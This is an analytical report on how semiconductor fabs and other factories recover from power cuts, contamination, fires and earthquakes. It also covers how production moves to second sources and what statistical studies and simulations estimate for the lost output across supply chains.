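On 15 June 2019 a power cut of about 13 minutes stopped the fabs in Yokkaichi, Japan, that Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) shared with the American company Western Digital. The fabs made flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Two weeks later Western Digital said it would lose about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of flash, which an analyst estimated was roughly half its quarterly supply. The company expected the fabs to return to normal in mid-July, a month after the outage.

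The damage starts with the wafers inside the tools. A furnace may hold more than a hundred, and if it cools at the wrong moment, they all have the wrong film. An etching tool that stops halfway leaves a hole of the wrong depth. Engineers usually can't just resume the step, because the wafer's surface has changed in the meantime.

Wafers waiting between tools are also at risk. After some cleaning steps, a fab has only a few hours to start the next step before oxygen and moisture in the air spoil the wafer's surface. If the tools take days to restart, every wafer waiting at one of those points will exceed the time limit. Engineers can clean and reuse some of them but have to scrap others.

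Restarting the tools is slow because most of them work in a vacuum. When the pumps stop, the pressure in a chamber rises, and flakes of old film can come off its walls. Technicians then have to clean the chamber, pump it down, bring it back to temperature and run test wafers. The cleanroom's fans also stop, so dust settles and the temperature drifts. Batteries and generators usually protect safety systems and some critical tools, but backing up a whole large fab would take something like a small power station.

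Ruined wafers appear to have been an important part of the loss at Yokkaichi. Half a quarter's supply is about six and a half weeks of production, and the recovery took about four and a half weeks. Even if the fabs made nothing during the recovery, at least two weeks' worth of the lost output must have been wafers already on the line. This calculation relies on the analyst's estimate. The owners were also in no great hurry, because the world had too much flash memory in early 2019 and prices were low.

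Other short outages did much less harm. On 31 December 2019, a power cut of about one minute stopped some of Samsung's memory lines in Hwaseong, South Korea, and the company expected to restart them in two or three days.

### Austin after the Texas freeze

In February 2021 a winter storm overloaded the Texas power grid, and the city utility in Austin told its largest industrial customers to shut down. Samsung's fab lost power for several days, starting on 16 February. The company had some warning, so it could finish or remove some of the wafers in its tools and shut down the equipment in an orderly way.

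Production was close to normal at the end of March, about six weeks later. Samsung told investors that the stoppage had affected about 71,000 wafers, worth 300 to 400 billion won (roughly $270 million to $360 million).

The blackout in Austin was hundreds of times as long as the one in Yokkaichi, but the recovery took only about one and a half times as long. The warning probably helped. Most of the recovery time also seems to come from stopping and restarting at all, so the length of the outage matters less. A fab has to check and restart nearly every tool whether it loses power for an hour or a day. After several days, conditions in the building also start to deteriorate, as water stands in the pipes and humidity rises. In Texas, the pipes were also at risk of freezing.

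Two other chipmakers in the city lost power in the same storm. NXP had resumed initial operations at its two fabs by 11 March and estimated that it had lost about a month of wafer production. Infineon did not expect to regain its previous output until June, about four months after the storm. It is unclear why Infineon's fab took so much longer to recover.

### Good tools and bad wafers

In January 2019 TSMC noticed that some wafers from a fab in Tainan had unusually low yields, although the building, utilities and tools were all sound. Engineers traced the problem to a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive polymer that lithography depends on. The supplier had treated one component abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the liquid.

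TSMC scrapped about 10,000 wafers on its 12- and 16-nanometre processes according to early press reports, and up to 100,000 according to later ones. The higher figure would be more than Samsung lost in Austin. TSMC estimated that the problem would cut its first-quarter revenue by about $550 million, most of which it expected to make up in the second quarter.

The fab could use good photoresist as soon as engineers had found the cause, so there was almost nothing to repair, and a larger repair crew would not have helped. But the replacement wafers had to start from bare silicon, so customers waited up to a full cycle time. Earlier detection could have reduced the loss, because some defects only show up in electrical tests near the end of the process, and by then the fab may have used the same chemical on weeks of production.

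Contamination can reduce output as much as a power cut. In early 2022, Western Digital lost at least 6.5 exabytes of flash memory to contaminated materials at Yokkaichi and a sister factory in Kitakami, slightly more than it expected to lose from the 2019 power cut at Yokkaichi.

### Recovery time by type of damage

| Case | What was lost | First restart | Full recovery | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
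| AKM Nobeoka, 2020 | Structure, cleanroom, tools | None | Apparently never | The factory |
| SK Hynix Wuxi, 2013 | Part of cleanroom, some tools | 3 days (undamaged part) | 4.5 to 5 months | 1.7 to 2.5 months' output |
| Renesas Naka, 2021 | Clean air, 23 tools | 29 days | 97 days | About 7 weeks' output |
| Infineon Austin, 2021 | Power | – | About 4 months (forecast) | – |
| Samsung Austin, 2021 | Power for several days | – | About 6 weeks | 71,000 wafers |
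| NXP Austin, 2021 | Power | About 3 weeks | – | About a month's output |
| Yokkaichi, 2019 | Power for 13 minutes | – | About a month (forecast) | 6 exabytes (Western Digital's share) |
| Samsung Hwaseong, 2019 | Power for 1 minute | – | 2 to 3 days (forecast) | – |
| TSMC Tainan, 2019 | Wafers only | No stoppage | Following quarter | $550 million in delayed sales |
| SK Hynix M15X, June 2026 | Gas rooms | No stoppage | No stoppage | None reported |

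Fabs that lost only power generally recovered in days to weeks, while those that lost clean air and some tools took three to five months. The one that lost its structure did not resume production. The clearest exception is Infineon, where a power loss kept production below normal for about as long as the fire did at Naka.

Within each group, the obvious measures of size predict little. The fire at Naka burned 5% of one cleanroom floor and stopped the whole line. Recovery there depended on how far the soot had spread and how soon the last replacement tool would arrive. Naka lost three of its seven copper plating machines. The other four could in principle have supported 57% of normal output, which is one reason Renesas could restart before it had replaced everything.

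### Leading-edge and older fabs

The measured recoveries do not clearly show that the newest fabs are the slowest to restart. Austin comes closest to a fair comparison, because several fabs there lost power in the same storm. Samsung's was the most advanced, with processes down to 14 nanometres, while Infineon and NXP ran older processes on 200 mm wafers. Samsung recovered well before Infineon expected to. But Samsung is a much larger company with more engineers to send, and 14 nanometres was already several generations behind the newest processes in 2021.

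The other measurements at advanced fabs come from mild events, such as the M15X fires and the April 2024 earthquake, which spared TSMC's power supply and its most advanced scanners. There is no public record of a leading-edge logic fab recovering after losing a large part of its cleanroom. The line that burned at Naka made chips at 40 nanometres and above, and the Wuxi fab made memory.

The case for slower restarts therefore rests mostly on expert judgement. Faruqui's estimates for the aftermath of a strike imply that a 3-nanometre fab takes two to three times as long to return to full volume as a 28-nanometre one. That is plausible, since a newer process has more steps and tighter tolerances, so more tools need requalifying. But he was describing fabs that had stood idle without damage. The same factor may not apply when the delay comes from rebuilding a cleanroom, since work such as cleaning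 soot off walls should take about as long in either fab.

Replacing destroyed tools could make a bigger difference. Renesas needed machines such as platers and polishers, and got the last one after 69 days, with a government asking toolmakers to put Renesas first. The most advanced chips also need extreme ultraviolet lithography scanners. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and they normally take months to install and bring into production. If a leading-edge fab lost several of them, the wait for replacements could easily be longer than Naka's whole recovery.

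## Emergency transfer of production to other factories

When a factory needs months of repair, or never reopens, its customers look for someone else to make its products. Toyota's suppliers have had two well-known emergencies of this kind. In one, dozens of other companies were making the missing part within days, but nobody could do that in the other.

### Brake valves and piston rings

Early on 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the machines that the car-parts maker Aisin Seiki used to drill its brake valves. On 16 July 2007, an earthquake stopped production at the factory of Riken, which made half of Japan's piston rings, the metal rings that seal an engine's pistons against the cylinder walls. Whitney, Luo and Heller (2014) visited both companies, interviewed managers, and compared the two recoveries in *The Benefits and Constraints of Temporary Sourcing Diversification in Supply Chain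 Disruption*.

Aisin supplied about 90% of the brake valves Toyota bought in Japan and made them all in one building. Toyota had two or three days' stock. By 5 February all its Japanese assembly lines had stopped. But the fire had spared the supply of metal castings and the area where workers assembled the valves, so the only missing stage was drilling holes of various sizes and angles into the castings. Other firms got the drawings from Aisin and began setting up production within a day. About 62 of them eventually made valves, and the first acceptable ones arrived on 7 February. By 10 February all the Toyota group's plants were back at their previous volumes.

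Toyota lost four and a half days of production, while Aisin lost at least five weeks. According to *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* in MIT Sloan Management Review, the technology was mature and not proprietary, and one of the firms that helped was a six-person prototype maker that made its own drills. The main technical obstacle seems to have been the number of different valves, since nearly every car model needed its own.

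Whitney and colleagues found that outsiders never supplied more than about 30% of what Aisin needed, a smaller role than they have in the popular story. Aisin and its group companies drilled most of the castings themselves, with slower methods, until the original machines were running again.

At Riken, customers and equipment makers sent about 650 people to repair the factory, but no other company made its rings. Production restarted after a week and recovered fully within two weeks. Toyota stopped all twelve of its Japanese plants and lost production of more than 120,000 cars. Matsuo writes that other suppliers did substitute for Riken's output, as they had for Aisin's. Whitney and colleagues' contrary account is more reliable, because they interviewed people who had worked on the recovery and both companies checked the text for accuracy.

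Whitney and colleagues argue that the difference was specificity. The more specific a part and its manufacturing process are, the fewer companies can step in. A brake valve has to fit a particular car, but almost any competent machine shop can drill one. Riken and its customers spend about three years developing a piston ring and its production method together with the engine, so even another piston ring maker could not copy that work on short notice. Whitney and colleagues expect most parts of complex products to be more like the rings than the valves.

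They also doubt that the cooperation at Aisin depended on Japanese business culture, since Riken had the same culture and similar relationships with its customers. They cite Rotoflex, a Swiss maker of dyes for food packaging, as an example from outside Japan. After a fire destroyed 80% of its facilities in 2005, three other companies started production for it without a contract, though they later bargained hard.

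Two cases can't establish a rule, and these also differed in how long repairs would take. Riken's machines could be repaired within a week or two, so nobody had much reason to spend that time learning to make its rings. Aisin needed new or refurbished machines, which would take weeks or months, so even clumsy substitutes were worth having. The three years of joint development are still good evidence that the rings would have been very hard to replace, but we don't know what Toyota and its suppliers would have managed if Riken's factory had burned down.

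### How specific is a chip?

A product can be specific in its design, its manufacturing process, or both. The brake valve had a specific design and a generic process. Naka's car microcontrollers had a specific process and a mostly generic design. Matsuo points out that no other fab could easily make them. Renesas sold them from a catalogue, but each buyer's software made the finished device specific to that buyer.

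The process is specific to a fab because a chip is designed for transistors with particular electrical behaviour, and that behaviour depends on hundreds of steps in the fab. Two fabs may both run "90-nanometre" processes yet produce transistors that switch at different speeds or leak different amounts of current. Matsuo writes that moving a product between fabs that had belonged to different companies was not trivial, even when the wafer size, basic technology and line width were the same.

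It follows that "making the chip elsewhere" covers several jobs of very different difficulty:

| Work needed | Move to a fab running the same process | Redesign for a different process | Switch to another maker's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout and masks | Reuse the layout, copy or adjust the masks | New layout and masks | None, if the chip is already in production |
| Tool recipes | Match to the original fab | Use the new fab's, then tune for the chip | None |
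| Buyer's software | Unchanged | Usually unchanged | Rewrite or adapt |
| Response times in the finished product | Check | Test again | Often retune |
| Buyer's approval | New line | New line and new version of the chip | New chip, maker and line |

The table is a simplification. For a simple part such as a diode, which has no software and few electrical properties that matter, switching to another maker's product may be the easiest of the three. For a microcontroller, switching is usually the hardest for the buyer, even though the replacement chip may already be in a warehouse.

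### Renesas's second sources in 2011

Renesas pursued more than one of these options after the earthquake. Its March 2011 letter to customers listed moving production to other factories and offering alternative devices as separate measures. By June, according to Matsuo, other Renesas factories and outside foundries were supplying about 10% of Naka's former capacity, and the company expected them to supply half by October.

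Renesas planned to move production of the car microcontrollers to its own factories at Saijo and Tsugaru and to GlobalFoundries, an American-based contract chipmaker. It planned to move production of the phone chips from the 300 mm line to the same two factories and to TSMC, which had already worked with Renesas on processes down to 65 nanometres, as Sebt, of Renesas's American subsidiary, told ElectroIQ.

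GlobalFoundries was a reasonable choice, even though foundries did not then make car microcontrollers. Its site in Singapore had once been a Hitachi fab, like Naka, and Renesas had kept some production there. Matsuo writes that some of Renesas's engineers knew it could serve as an alternative. A shared origin doesn't guarantee identical processes, especially after a change of owner, but it means engineers know which recipes the fab once ran and which machines it probably still has. Tsugaru was also a former Hitachi plant. Saijo had belonged to Mitsubishi Electric, so transfers there were presumably harder.

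The obstacles that had kept carmakers dependent on Naka also slowed the transfers. Not all of them applied to every transfer, but the need to meet the car industry's quality standard always did. A fab used to consumer chips needed investment and process changes to meet it. Denso, for example, normally expected samples of a car chip three years ahead, compared with one year for a consumer chip. An emergency could shorten that, but some reliability tests run chips hot for weeks to imitate years of use, and engineers would learn less from those tests if they shortened them much.

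Every transfer also required line certification, because any line outside Naka counted as a new one. Software was a problem only for buyers who switched to another company's microcontroller. Matsuo discusses response time as a difference between two companies' chips, but a buyer would probably also want to check it after production moved to another fab.

It is unclear whether the 10% in June referred to finished chips or to wafer input. If it meant finished chips, Renesas must have started the wafers by about April, so the chips were probably products that the other fabs could already make or nearly make. If it meant wafer input, customers would not have received the chips until August or September. Either way, it took about three months to replace a tenth of Naka's production, whereas Aisin's helpers delivered their first valves in less than a week.

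### Did other factories reach half?

The total supply that Renesas restored by mid-September combined Naka's output with substitute production. The company's annual report does not give the split, and the four clues to it don't agree very well.

One is Naka's own output. Renesas had expected Naka's new chips to reach only about 35% of the old supply in late September, which would leave 65% for other factories and stock. But Naka was running at about 90% of its capacity that month, so if "output" meant wafers started, the other factories needed to provide only about 10%. The planned share of half falls between 10% and 65%, but that range is too wide to be a useful check.

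Sebt's figures are just as ambiguous. In August he said that outside fabs had added 5 to 10% to capacity, but did not say whose capacity he meant. If he meant the whole company's, of which Naka was 15%, outside fabs were replacing between a third and two-thirds of Naka's capacity. If he meant Naka's, he was only repeating the June figure.

Sales are more informative. In its results for July to September, Renesas (2011) reported microcontroller sales of 87.5 billion yen, 8.8% lower than a year earlier. Naka had made a little under 20% of the company's microcontrollers, and Renesas planned to ship nothing new from the factory until the end of August. So even if the lost production at Naka caused the entire decline, Renesas had replaced more than half of the factory's usual microcontroller sales from other sources. The company blamed the decline mainly on weak sales of chips for computers and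 consumer electronics. However, old stock and surviving wafers from Naka may have covered much of the gap, so the total amount replaced is only an upper limit on what the transfers contributed.

The fourth clue is a forecast in the same results, dated 31 October, that supply would return to its old level in the following half-year. This is hard to reconcile with a recovery in mid-September, though the forecast may refer to the half-year as a whole.

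I think Renesas probably moved a substantial share of Naka's production, but there is no good evidence that it reached half. In May, Renesas had said that its other factories could make only about half of Naka's products, so getting half the volume from elsewhere would have required moving nearly all of those products or a large contribution from the foundries. CIOL reported in June that outsourcing would restore much of the supply, but that faster repair at Naka was the main reason Renesas could bring its target date forward. Repair therefore seems to have determined the date, while the transfers supplied chips that Naka could not make when only partly recovered.

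### Substitutes for Nobeoka's audio chips

Repairs restored no production after the 2020 fire at Nobeoka, so AKM's customers depended entirely on transfers and redesigns. Asahi Kasei arranged for Renesas to make some of the lost chips. This was a sensible choice, but Renesas had its own fire five months after the one at Nobeoka.

Many makers of audio equipment redesigned their products around converters from competitors such as ESS Technology and Texas Instruments rather than wait. The German company RME, for example, released a version of its ADI-2 converter with an ESS chip in 2021, about a year after the fire. The substitutes did the same job but needed different supporting circuits and control software, and some customers cared about small differences in sound.

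Headphone amplifiers are not safety-critical, so redesigning one avoids most of the approvals that the car industry requires, but it can still take most of a year.

### TSMC's extra microcontrollers in 2021

By 2021, the car industry's second source of microcontrollers had become its main one. Foundries made none of these chips at the time of the Naka earthquake in 2011. Ten years later, TSMC made about 70% of them, according to a widely quoted estimate from the research company IHS Markit. Renesas and its competitors had each diversified away from their own fabs, but they had all moved production to TSMC, which made the industry as a whole more concentrated.

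When cars ran short of chips that winter, TSMC therefore had the designs, the masks and most of the approvals already. It needed only to start more wafers. In July 2021 it told investors that it had made about 30% more microcontrollers in the first half of the year than in the first half of 2020, and that it expected close to 60% more for the full year. If production in the two halves of 2020 was about equal, output in the second half of 2021 had to be about 90% higher than a year earlier:

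*(30% + 90%) / 2 = 60%*

So most of the increase came more than six months after carmakers began asking for it. Chips then had to pass through packaging, testing and several tiers of suppliers. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the whole process took seven or eight months. Carmakers were still cutting production in the autumn.

TSMC said it had taken the capacity from other industries but did not say which customers had to wait. Car chips brought in about 3% of its revenue in 2020, and microcontrollers were only part of that, so increasing microcontroller production by 60% needed capacity worth less than 2% of revenue. The share of wafers was probably higher, since car chips use older and cheaper processes. Makers of display drivers and power-management chips wanted the same kind of capacity, and those chips were also scarce, so some of the car chip shortage must have turned into shortages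 of other products.

This was the easiest kind of increase to arrange, because the same company was making the same chips in its own fabs, and it still took most of a year. It was possible only because car chips made up so little of TSMC's output. If they had already used a third of its capacity, making 60% more of them would have taken another fifth of TSMC's total capacity from other customers.

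### The Nexperia dispute in 2025

Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple, cheap chips such as transistors and diodes. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took temporary control of it on security grounds, and China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. Carmakers then had to find substitutes, as they would after a factory fire, even though no factory was damaged.

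Denso coped easily with the halt in Nexperia's chip exports. Its executive vice president said on 31 October that 99% of the Nexperia chips it used were general-purpose products, which it had replaced through other suppliers (Chiang and Hsiao, 2025, *Toyota, suppliers weather Nexperia chip export halt with minimal disruption*). For the remaining 1%, Denso was adjusting its designs and checking the changes with customers. This is roughly what Whitney and colleagues' rule predicts, because a standard transistor's design and manufacturing process are both generic.

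It is less clear how much the substitutes helped. Denso had expected the interruption and built up stock. Chiang and Hsiao also do not say whether the 99% counts chips or types of chip. Honda and some European carmakers had more trouble with the same shortage. S&P Global Ratings found that companies with several suppliers did better than those that relied heavily on one.

The last 1% can also hold up a whole car. Suppose a car uses 100 types of Nexperia chip (an invented number), and its maker can replace 99 of them. The car still can't leave the factory without the last type, unless the maker has stock or is willing to fit the part later. The delay therefore depends on how long the hardest substitution takes, which a carmaker can't judge well from the average.

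Even a simple substitute needs approval. Sapna Amlani, a supply-chain director at Moody's, told Supply Chain Dive that the usual requirements include design and engineering-change documents, material certificates, measurements, process diagrams, control plans and approved reference samples. A buyer can prepare all this before a crisis. Amlani also noted that Nexperia could not resume wafer exports immediately after the political settlement in November because its European and Chinese units were still in dispute.

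### Portable designs instead of idle factories

If transfers are slow mainly because nobody has prepared them, companies could prepare them in advance. Takahiro Fujimoto, an economist who studies Japanese manufacturing, proposed this after the 2011 earthquake and calls it "virtual dualization". As Matsuo summarises it, a company keeps its design information portable so that it can quickly move production to a line that normally makes something else, rather than paying for a duplicate line that stands idle. Fujimoto accepts extra stock, standard parts and duplicate tools only where the supply chain stays competitive.

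To take over production of a chip, a second fab would need much more than the circuit design. It would also need masks, tool recipes, test programs and proof from trial wafers that its chips match the originals. The buyer would need to have approved the second line, or at least agreed on which tests would be enough for approval.

Riken's 2007 stoppage cost the Japanese car industry an estimated 100 billion yen. If the chance of such a stoppage is 2% a year (an invented figure), preventing it entirely is worth 2 billion yen a year to the industry, and a duplicate factory might easily cost more. But Riken put its own direct loss at only 1.5 billion yen, and 2% of that is 30 million yen a year. Riken therefore had little financial reason to pay for even a modest second source, unless it expected to lose customers. It considered spreading production over several sites but decided against it.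 Instead, it strengthened its buildings, anchored its machines and placed about a week's stock near its customers' factories.

Renesas went further in planning to make its production easier to move between factories. According to its annual report for 2011, it intended to reduce the variety of its manufacturing processes to support its plan for making products at more than one site. It would also tell customers whether an alternative factory existed and whether the masks for that factory were ready.

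Preparing every product for a second fab would be expensive because Renesas had about 100,000 products, compared with about 40,000 at foreign chipmakers of similar size. If each took 10 million yen to prepare, a figure used here only for illustration, the total would be a trillion yen, close to a full year's sales. The company would have to prepare only its most important products or reduce the number it offers. Matsuo favours more general-purpose chips, which would include functions some buyers don't need but might still cost less overall once the company counts the cost of second sources and stock. Carmakers would lose some of the benefits of custom parts, and Toyota in particular has long regarded those benefits as central to its quality.

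Preparations also become outdated, because engineers often adjust recipes and replace tools. A process that matched the original fab's in one year may not match it three years later. The surest way to keep a second source ready is to buy some chips from it regularly. Sebt said in 2011 that Renesas would keep using outside fabs after Naka recovered, partly for this reason. But regular orders have to be large enough to be worthwhile for the second fab, and splitting production loses some economies of scale. Matsuo adds that a line upgraded to make car-quality chips may be too expensive to compete for ordinary work the rest of the time.

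A more basic objection is that a portable design helps only if another factory has the capacity to make it. Fujimoto's proposal assumes that another line can interrupt its usual production, which would leave some of that line's customers without their chips. After the 2021 fire at Naka, Renesas said that other factories could make some of the affected chips, but that demand was too high for them to start immediately. Ten years of work on second sources had solved part of the technical problem, but the factories had no spare capacity.

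Portability is still probably the best value for chips that several fabs could make with modest changes, particularly if the owner also agrees in advance whose orders will be displaced. It helps much less when only one company's fabs have the chip's process, because preparing a transfer then means paying to redesign the chip for another company's process, and that second design may never go into production.

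## Statistical studies and simulations of lost output

How easily buyers can replace a missing part also determines how much output the rest of the economy loses while a factory is shut. A single case gives only a rough idea of that loss, because nobody knows what the factory's customers would have produced without the shutdown. Researchers with records of thousands of firms can compare those that depended on a damaged region with similar firms that did not. The 2011 earthquake suits this method because it came without warning and did most of its damage in one part of Japan.

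### American factories short of Japanese parts

*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) studies the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. In 2007 these subsidiaries bought about 22% of their inputs by value from Japan, compared with 1% for other multinationals in the US. The researchers used customs records to track each firm's monthly imports, and compared the Japanese subsidiaries with other multinationals weighted to match them in size and industry.

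Most of these firms had no monthly output figures, so the researchers used exports to Canada and Mexico instead, assuming that each firm exports a fixed share of its output there. They checked this measure against car plants, which do report monthly production. In May 2011, production at Japanese carmakers' North American plants was 59% below trend, and the export measure for all the Japanese subsidiaries was 53% below trend.

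The subsidiaries' imports of parts and materials fell by about half at the low point in June and returned to trend only in October. Output fell by roughly the same percentage, with no delay, even though imported inputs made up only about 35% of these firms' costs. Losing half of those imports took away about 17% of what the firms normally used.

### Why a $10 chip can stop a car

Economists measure this kind of rigidity with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 2 and one input becomes 1% more expensive, firms use about 2% less of it relative to the other. If it is zero, they use the two inputs in a fixed ratio, such as one steering wheel per car.

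For the Japanese subsidiaries, Boehm and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese inputs and those from elsewhere, and 0.03 between inputs in general and the firm's own labour and machinery. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.02 to 0.43 and 0.03 to 0.67. They also depend on the assumption that the firms could not quickly adjust their workforces and other purchases, because a firm that could freely cut both would shrink in step with its imports whatever the elasticity. The researchers found that the firms did not change their workforces much, which supports this assumption.

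Other multinationals that bought from Japan had a higher elasticity of substitution between Japanese and other inputs, about 0.6. One likely reason is that the Japanese subsidiaries got 86% of their imported inputs from within their own corporate groups, and many of those inputs were presumably custom parts.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A carmaker builds 100,000 cars a month. Each costs $30,000 to make and contains one $10 chip. If all other inputs stay the same, the standard formula is

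*share of normal output = [(1 − s) + s × q^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))*

where *s* is the chip's share of the car's cost (1/3,000), *q* is the share of the chips that still arrive, and *σ* is the elasticity. At an elasticity of zero this becomes *q*, and at one it becomes *q^s*.

| Chips missing | Cars lost if elasticity is 0 | Cars lost if elasticity is 0.2 | Cars lost if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
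| 20% | 20,000 | 12 | 7 |
| 90% | 90,000 | about 30,700 | 77 |

At an elasticity of substitution of zero, $200,000 worth of missing chips prevents the production of $600 million worth of cars. Raising the elasticity to just 0.2 reduces the loss to 12 cars. The estimate of 0.2 is an average over large bundles of parts, so using it for a single cheap chip would badly understate the loss. For the first few months, the right value for such a chip is probably very close to zero, because extra steel or labour cannot replace an engine controller.

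Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They put the market for integrated circuits at about $500 billion and the final goods that depend on them at about $5 trillion. If chip production became 5% less productive and everyone had time to adjust, the loss would be about 5% of the chip market, or $25 billion. In the short run, a 5% shortage of chips could stop production of 5% of the final goods, worth $250 billion. This is an upper limit, because some buyers have a second supplier. The loss also shrinks as rising prices shift the remaining chips to the most valuable products.

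### Losses passed along Japanese supply chains

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied how the damage spread between firms inside Japan. They used a credit agency's data on the suppliers and customers of about 750,000 firms before the earthquake. They identified 20,861 firms with headquarters in the disaster area, then counted how many links separated every other firm from that group. Firms five or more links away served as the comparison. They left out all firms in the four worst-hit prefectures so that local damage would not distort the results.

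| Relation to firms in the disaster area | Reduction in sales growth over the following year |
|---|---|
| Direct customers | 3.8 percentage points |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 points |
| Direct suppliers | 3.1 points |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 points |

Two checks make other explanations for these losses less likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the real supply links with random ones. The effect remained when they looked only at western Japan, where the power grid runs at a different frequency and the earthquake caused no meaningful shortage of electricity. For single-plant firms, the losses suffered by direct customers and direct suppliers were smaller, at 2.3 points each.

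Carvalho and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the national cost. Its inputs are the supply links, the elasticities and the share of capital the disaster destroyed, which they set at 32.5% based on government estimates. The model implies that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, and that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

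Carvalho and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 1.2 between different inputs, well above Boehm and colleagues' 0.2. Much of the gap is probably because Boehm and colleagues measured the six months after the earthquake, while Carvalho and colleagues measured a full year, which gave buyers more time to find other suppliers. A study of Indian factories that Carvalho and colleagues cite found elasticities of 4.7 to 8 over seven years. These studies cover different firms and define inputs differently, so they do not show exactly how fast substitution becomes easier, but it plausibly does become easier over time.

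The Japanese study largely misses the Naka factory, even though it covers the same earthquake. Naka is in Ibaraki, outside the official disaster area, and the data locate each firm by its headquarters, so Renesas does not count as a damaged firm. If a carmaker lost sales for lack of Renesas chips and also bought from firms in the disaster area, the study would attribute the whole loss to those firms. The data also don't record which damaged firms received outside helpers. The study can therefore show that a long stoppage is expensive for customers, but it can't show how much outside help shortens a stoppage.

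### Simulating how a shortage spreads

Unlike annual sales figures, simulations can follow a shortage day by day. *Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes* (Inoue and Todo, 2018) simulates 887,715 Japanese firms and 3.2 million supply links. Each firm in the model keeps some days' worth of inputs in stock and produces only as much as its scarcest input allows. Firms in the same industry make interchangeable products, but a buyer can get them only from its existing suppliers.

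Three numbers determine how the simulated economy recovers: the stock each firm holds, the days a damaged firm stays shut, and the share of its remaining damage it repairs each day. Inoue and Todo tried thousands of combinations and chose the one that best matched Japan's industrial production after the earthquake. In that combination, firms held an average of nine days' stock, and damaged firms stayed shut for six days and repaired 2.5% of their remaining damage each day. At that rate, a firm repairs half its damage in 28 days and 90% in 91. When they ran the simulation without recovery, national output fell almost to zero, so the result depends heavily on how fast firms recover.

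These numbers do not fit a chip factory well. By day 82, when Naka restarted mass production, a typical damaged firm in the simulation would have repaired about 85% of its damage. It could also sell its products immediately, while Renesas's customers still had to wait for wafers to go through the line. But many chip buyers could draw on more than nine days' stock. Inoue and Todo intended the repair rate to represent everything that helped the economy recover, including overtime and new suppliers, so it does not measure how fast firms repaired their plants.

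The simulated loss may also be too large. It is 11.4 trillion yen in the first year, more than 2% of Japan's GDP, whereas Carvalho and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to about 0.5%. One reason for the difference is that Inoue and Todo fitted their model to mining and manufacturing, which they acknowledge may suffer more from missing parts than the rest of the economy.

In Inoue and Todo's model, a firm repairs its damage more slowly if many of its suppliers and customers are also damaged. If half of them are, the firm takes 55 days instead of 28 to repair half its damage. Inoue and Todo based this on earlier evidence that damaged firms recovered faster in 2011 when they had trading partners outside the disaster area. This evidence is the closest these studies come to measuring mutual aid, though firms with distant partners may also have been larger or better managed. If it reflects aid,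 a damaged cluster of fabs that mostly trade with each other would recover more slowly than a lone damaged fab.

The simulation also suggests that total losses grow more slowly than direct damage, since a factory that has already stopped for lack of one part loses nothing more when a second part runs out. For a predicted earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, the direct damage was 12 times that of 2011, but the total loss was only about 4.5 times as large.

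Estimates of how far stoppages spread depend on which products count as substitutes. Inoue and Todo (2024), in *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products*, simulated 183,951 separate plants and sorted their output into 2,396 products instead of 595 industries. Stoppages spread further with the finer categories, because another supplier in the same industry often doesn't make the product a buyer needs. Even 2,396 categories are far too few for chips, since Renesas alone had about 100,000 products.

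### Estimating repair time at a single plant

Engineers approach the problem from the other end, by estimating how badly an earthquake would damage a particular plant and how long repairs would take. The usual tool is a fragility curve, which gives the chance of damage at each level of shaking. Hazus, the loss-estimation software of the US emergency agency FEMA, uses such curves for buildings, including high-technology factories. A common form is

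*chance of damage at least this severe = Φ(ln(a/θ)/β)*

where *a* is the peak acceleration, *θ* is the acceleration at which the chance reaches 50%, and *β* determines how gradually the chance rises. *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The model then assigns a repair time to each level of damage and takes the average.

The numbers below are invented, and chosen so that the averages are close to Toshiba's recoveries. Here *θ* is 300 gals for moderate damage and 900 gals for severe damage, and *β* is 0.5.

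| Damage | Days to restore | Chance at 400 gals | Chance at 800 gals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or none | 5 | 28% | 2% |
| Moderate | 35 | 67% | 57% |
| Severe | 150 | 5% | 41% |
| Average recovery | | 33 days | 81 days |

Any one plant would take either about five weeks or about five months to recover, so the average of 81 days is an unlikely outcome. An owner who holds 81 days of stock would have far too much in most cases and far too little in the rest.

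The repair times are the weakest part of a model like this, because modellers must base them on judgement or past recoveries. If they come from plants that received a lot of help, as Naka did, the model assumes the same help next time. The model can show the benefit of a faster repair, but not whether 2,500 helpers would achieve it.

The problem is harder when several fabs are in one area, because similar buildings on similar ground tend to fail together. Their risks are linked, as were those of the suppliers that all depended on Naka. If several fabs failed at once, their owners would need the same technicians and spare parts at the same time, and 150 days might be too short for all of them.

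### What models of a Taiwan crisis assume

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated in February the global cost of a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it. By its count, losing Taiwan's fabs would remove 62% of the supply of cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of the supply of less advanced ones. In the blockade scenario, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. A war between the US and China would also disrupt shipping and China's own chip exports, and world GDP would be 9.6%, or about $10.6 trillion, lower in the first year.

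These estimates assume that the output of industries using chips falls in proportion to chip supply, an elasticity of zero. The evidence from 2011 supports that for roughly the first six months. Over a full year, Carvalho and colleagues' higher elasticity suggests that buyers would find some substitutes. But the four worst-hit prefectures made only 4.6% of Japan's output and did not specialise heavily in any industry, so most buyers still had other suppliers. None of these studies covers buyers who had lost most of the world's supply of an essential part. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that switching chips also means changing software and certification. An elasticity near zero may therefore be realistic for leading-edge chips for well over six months.

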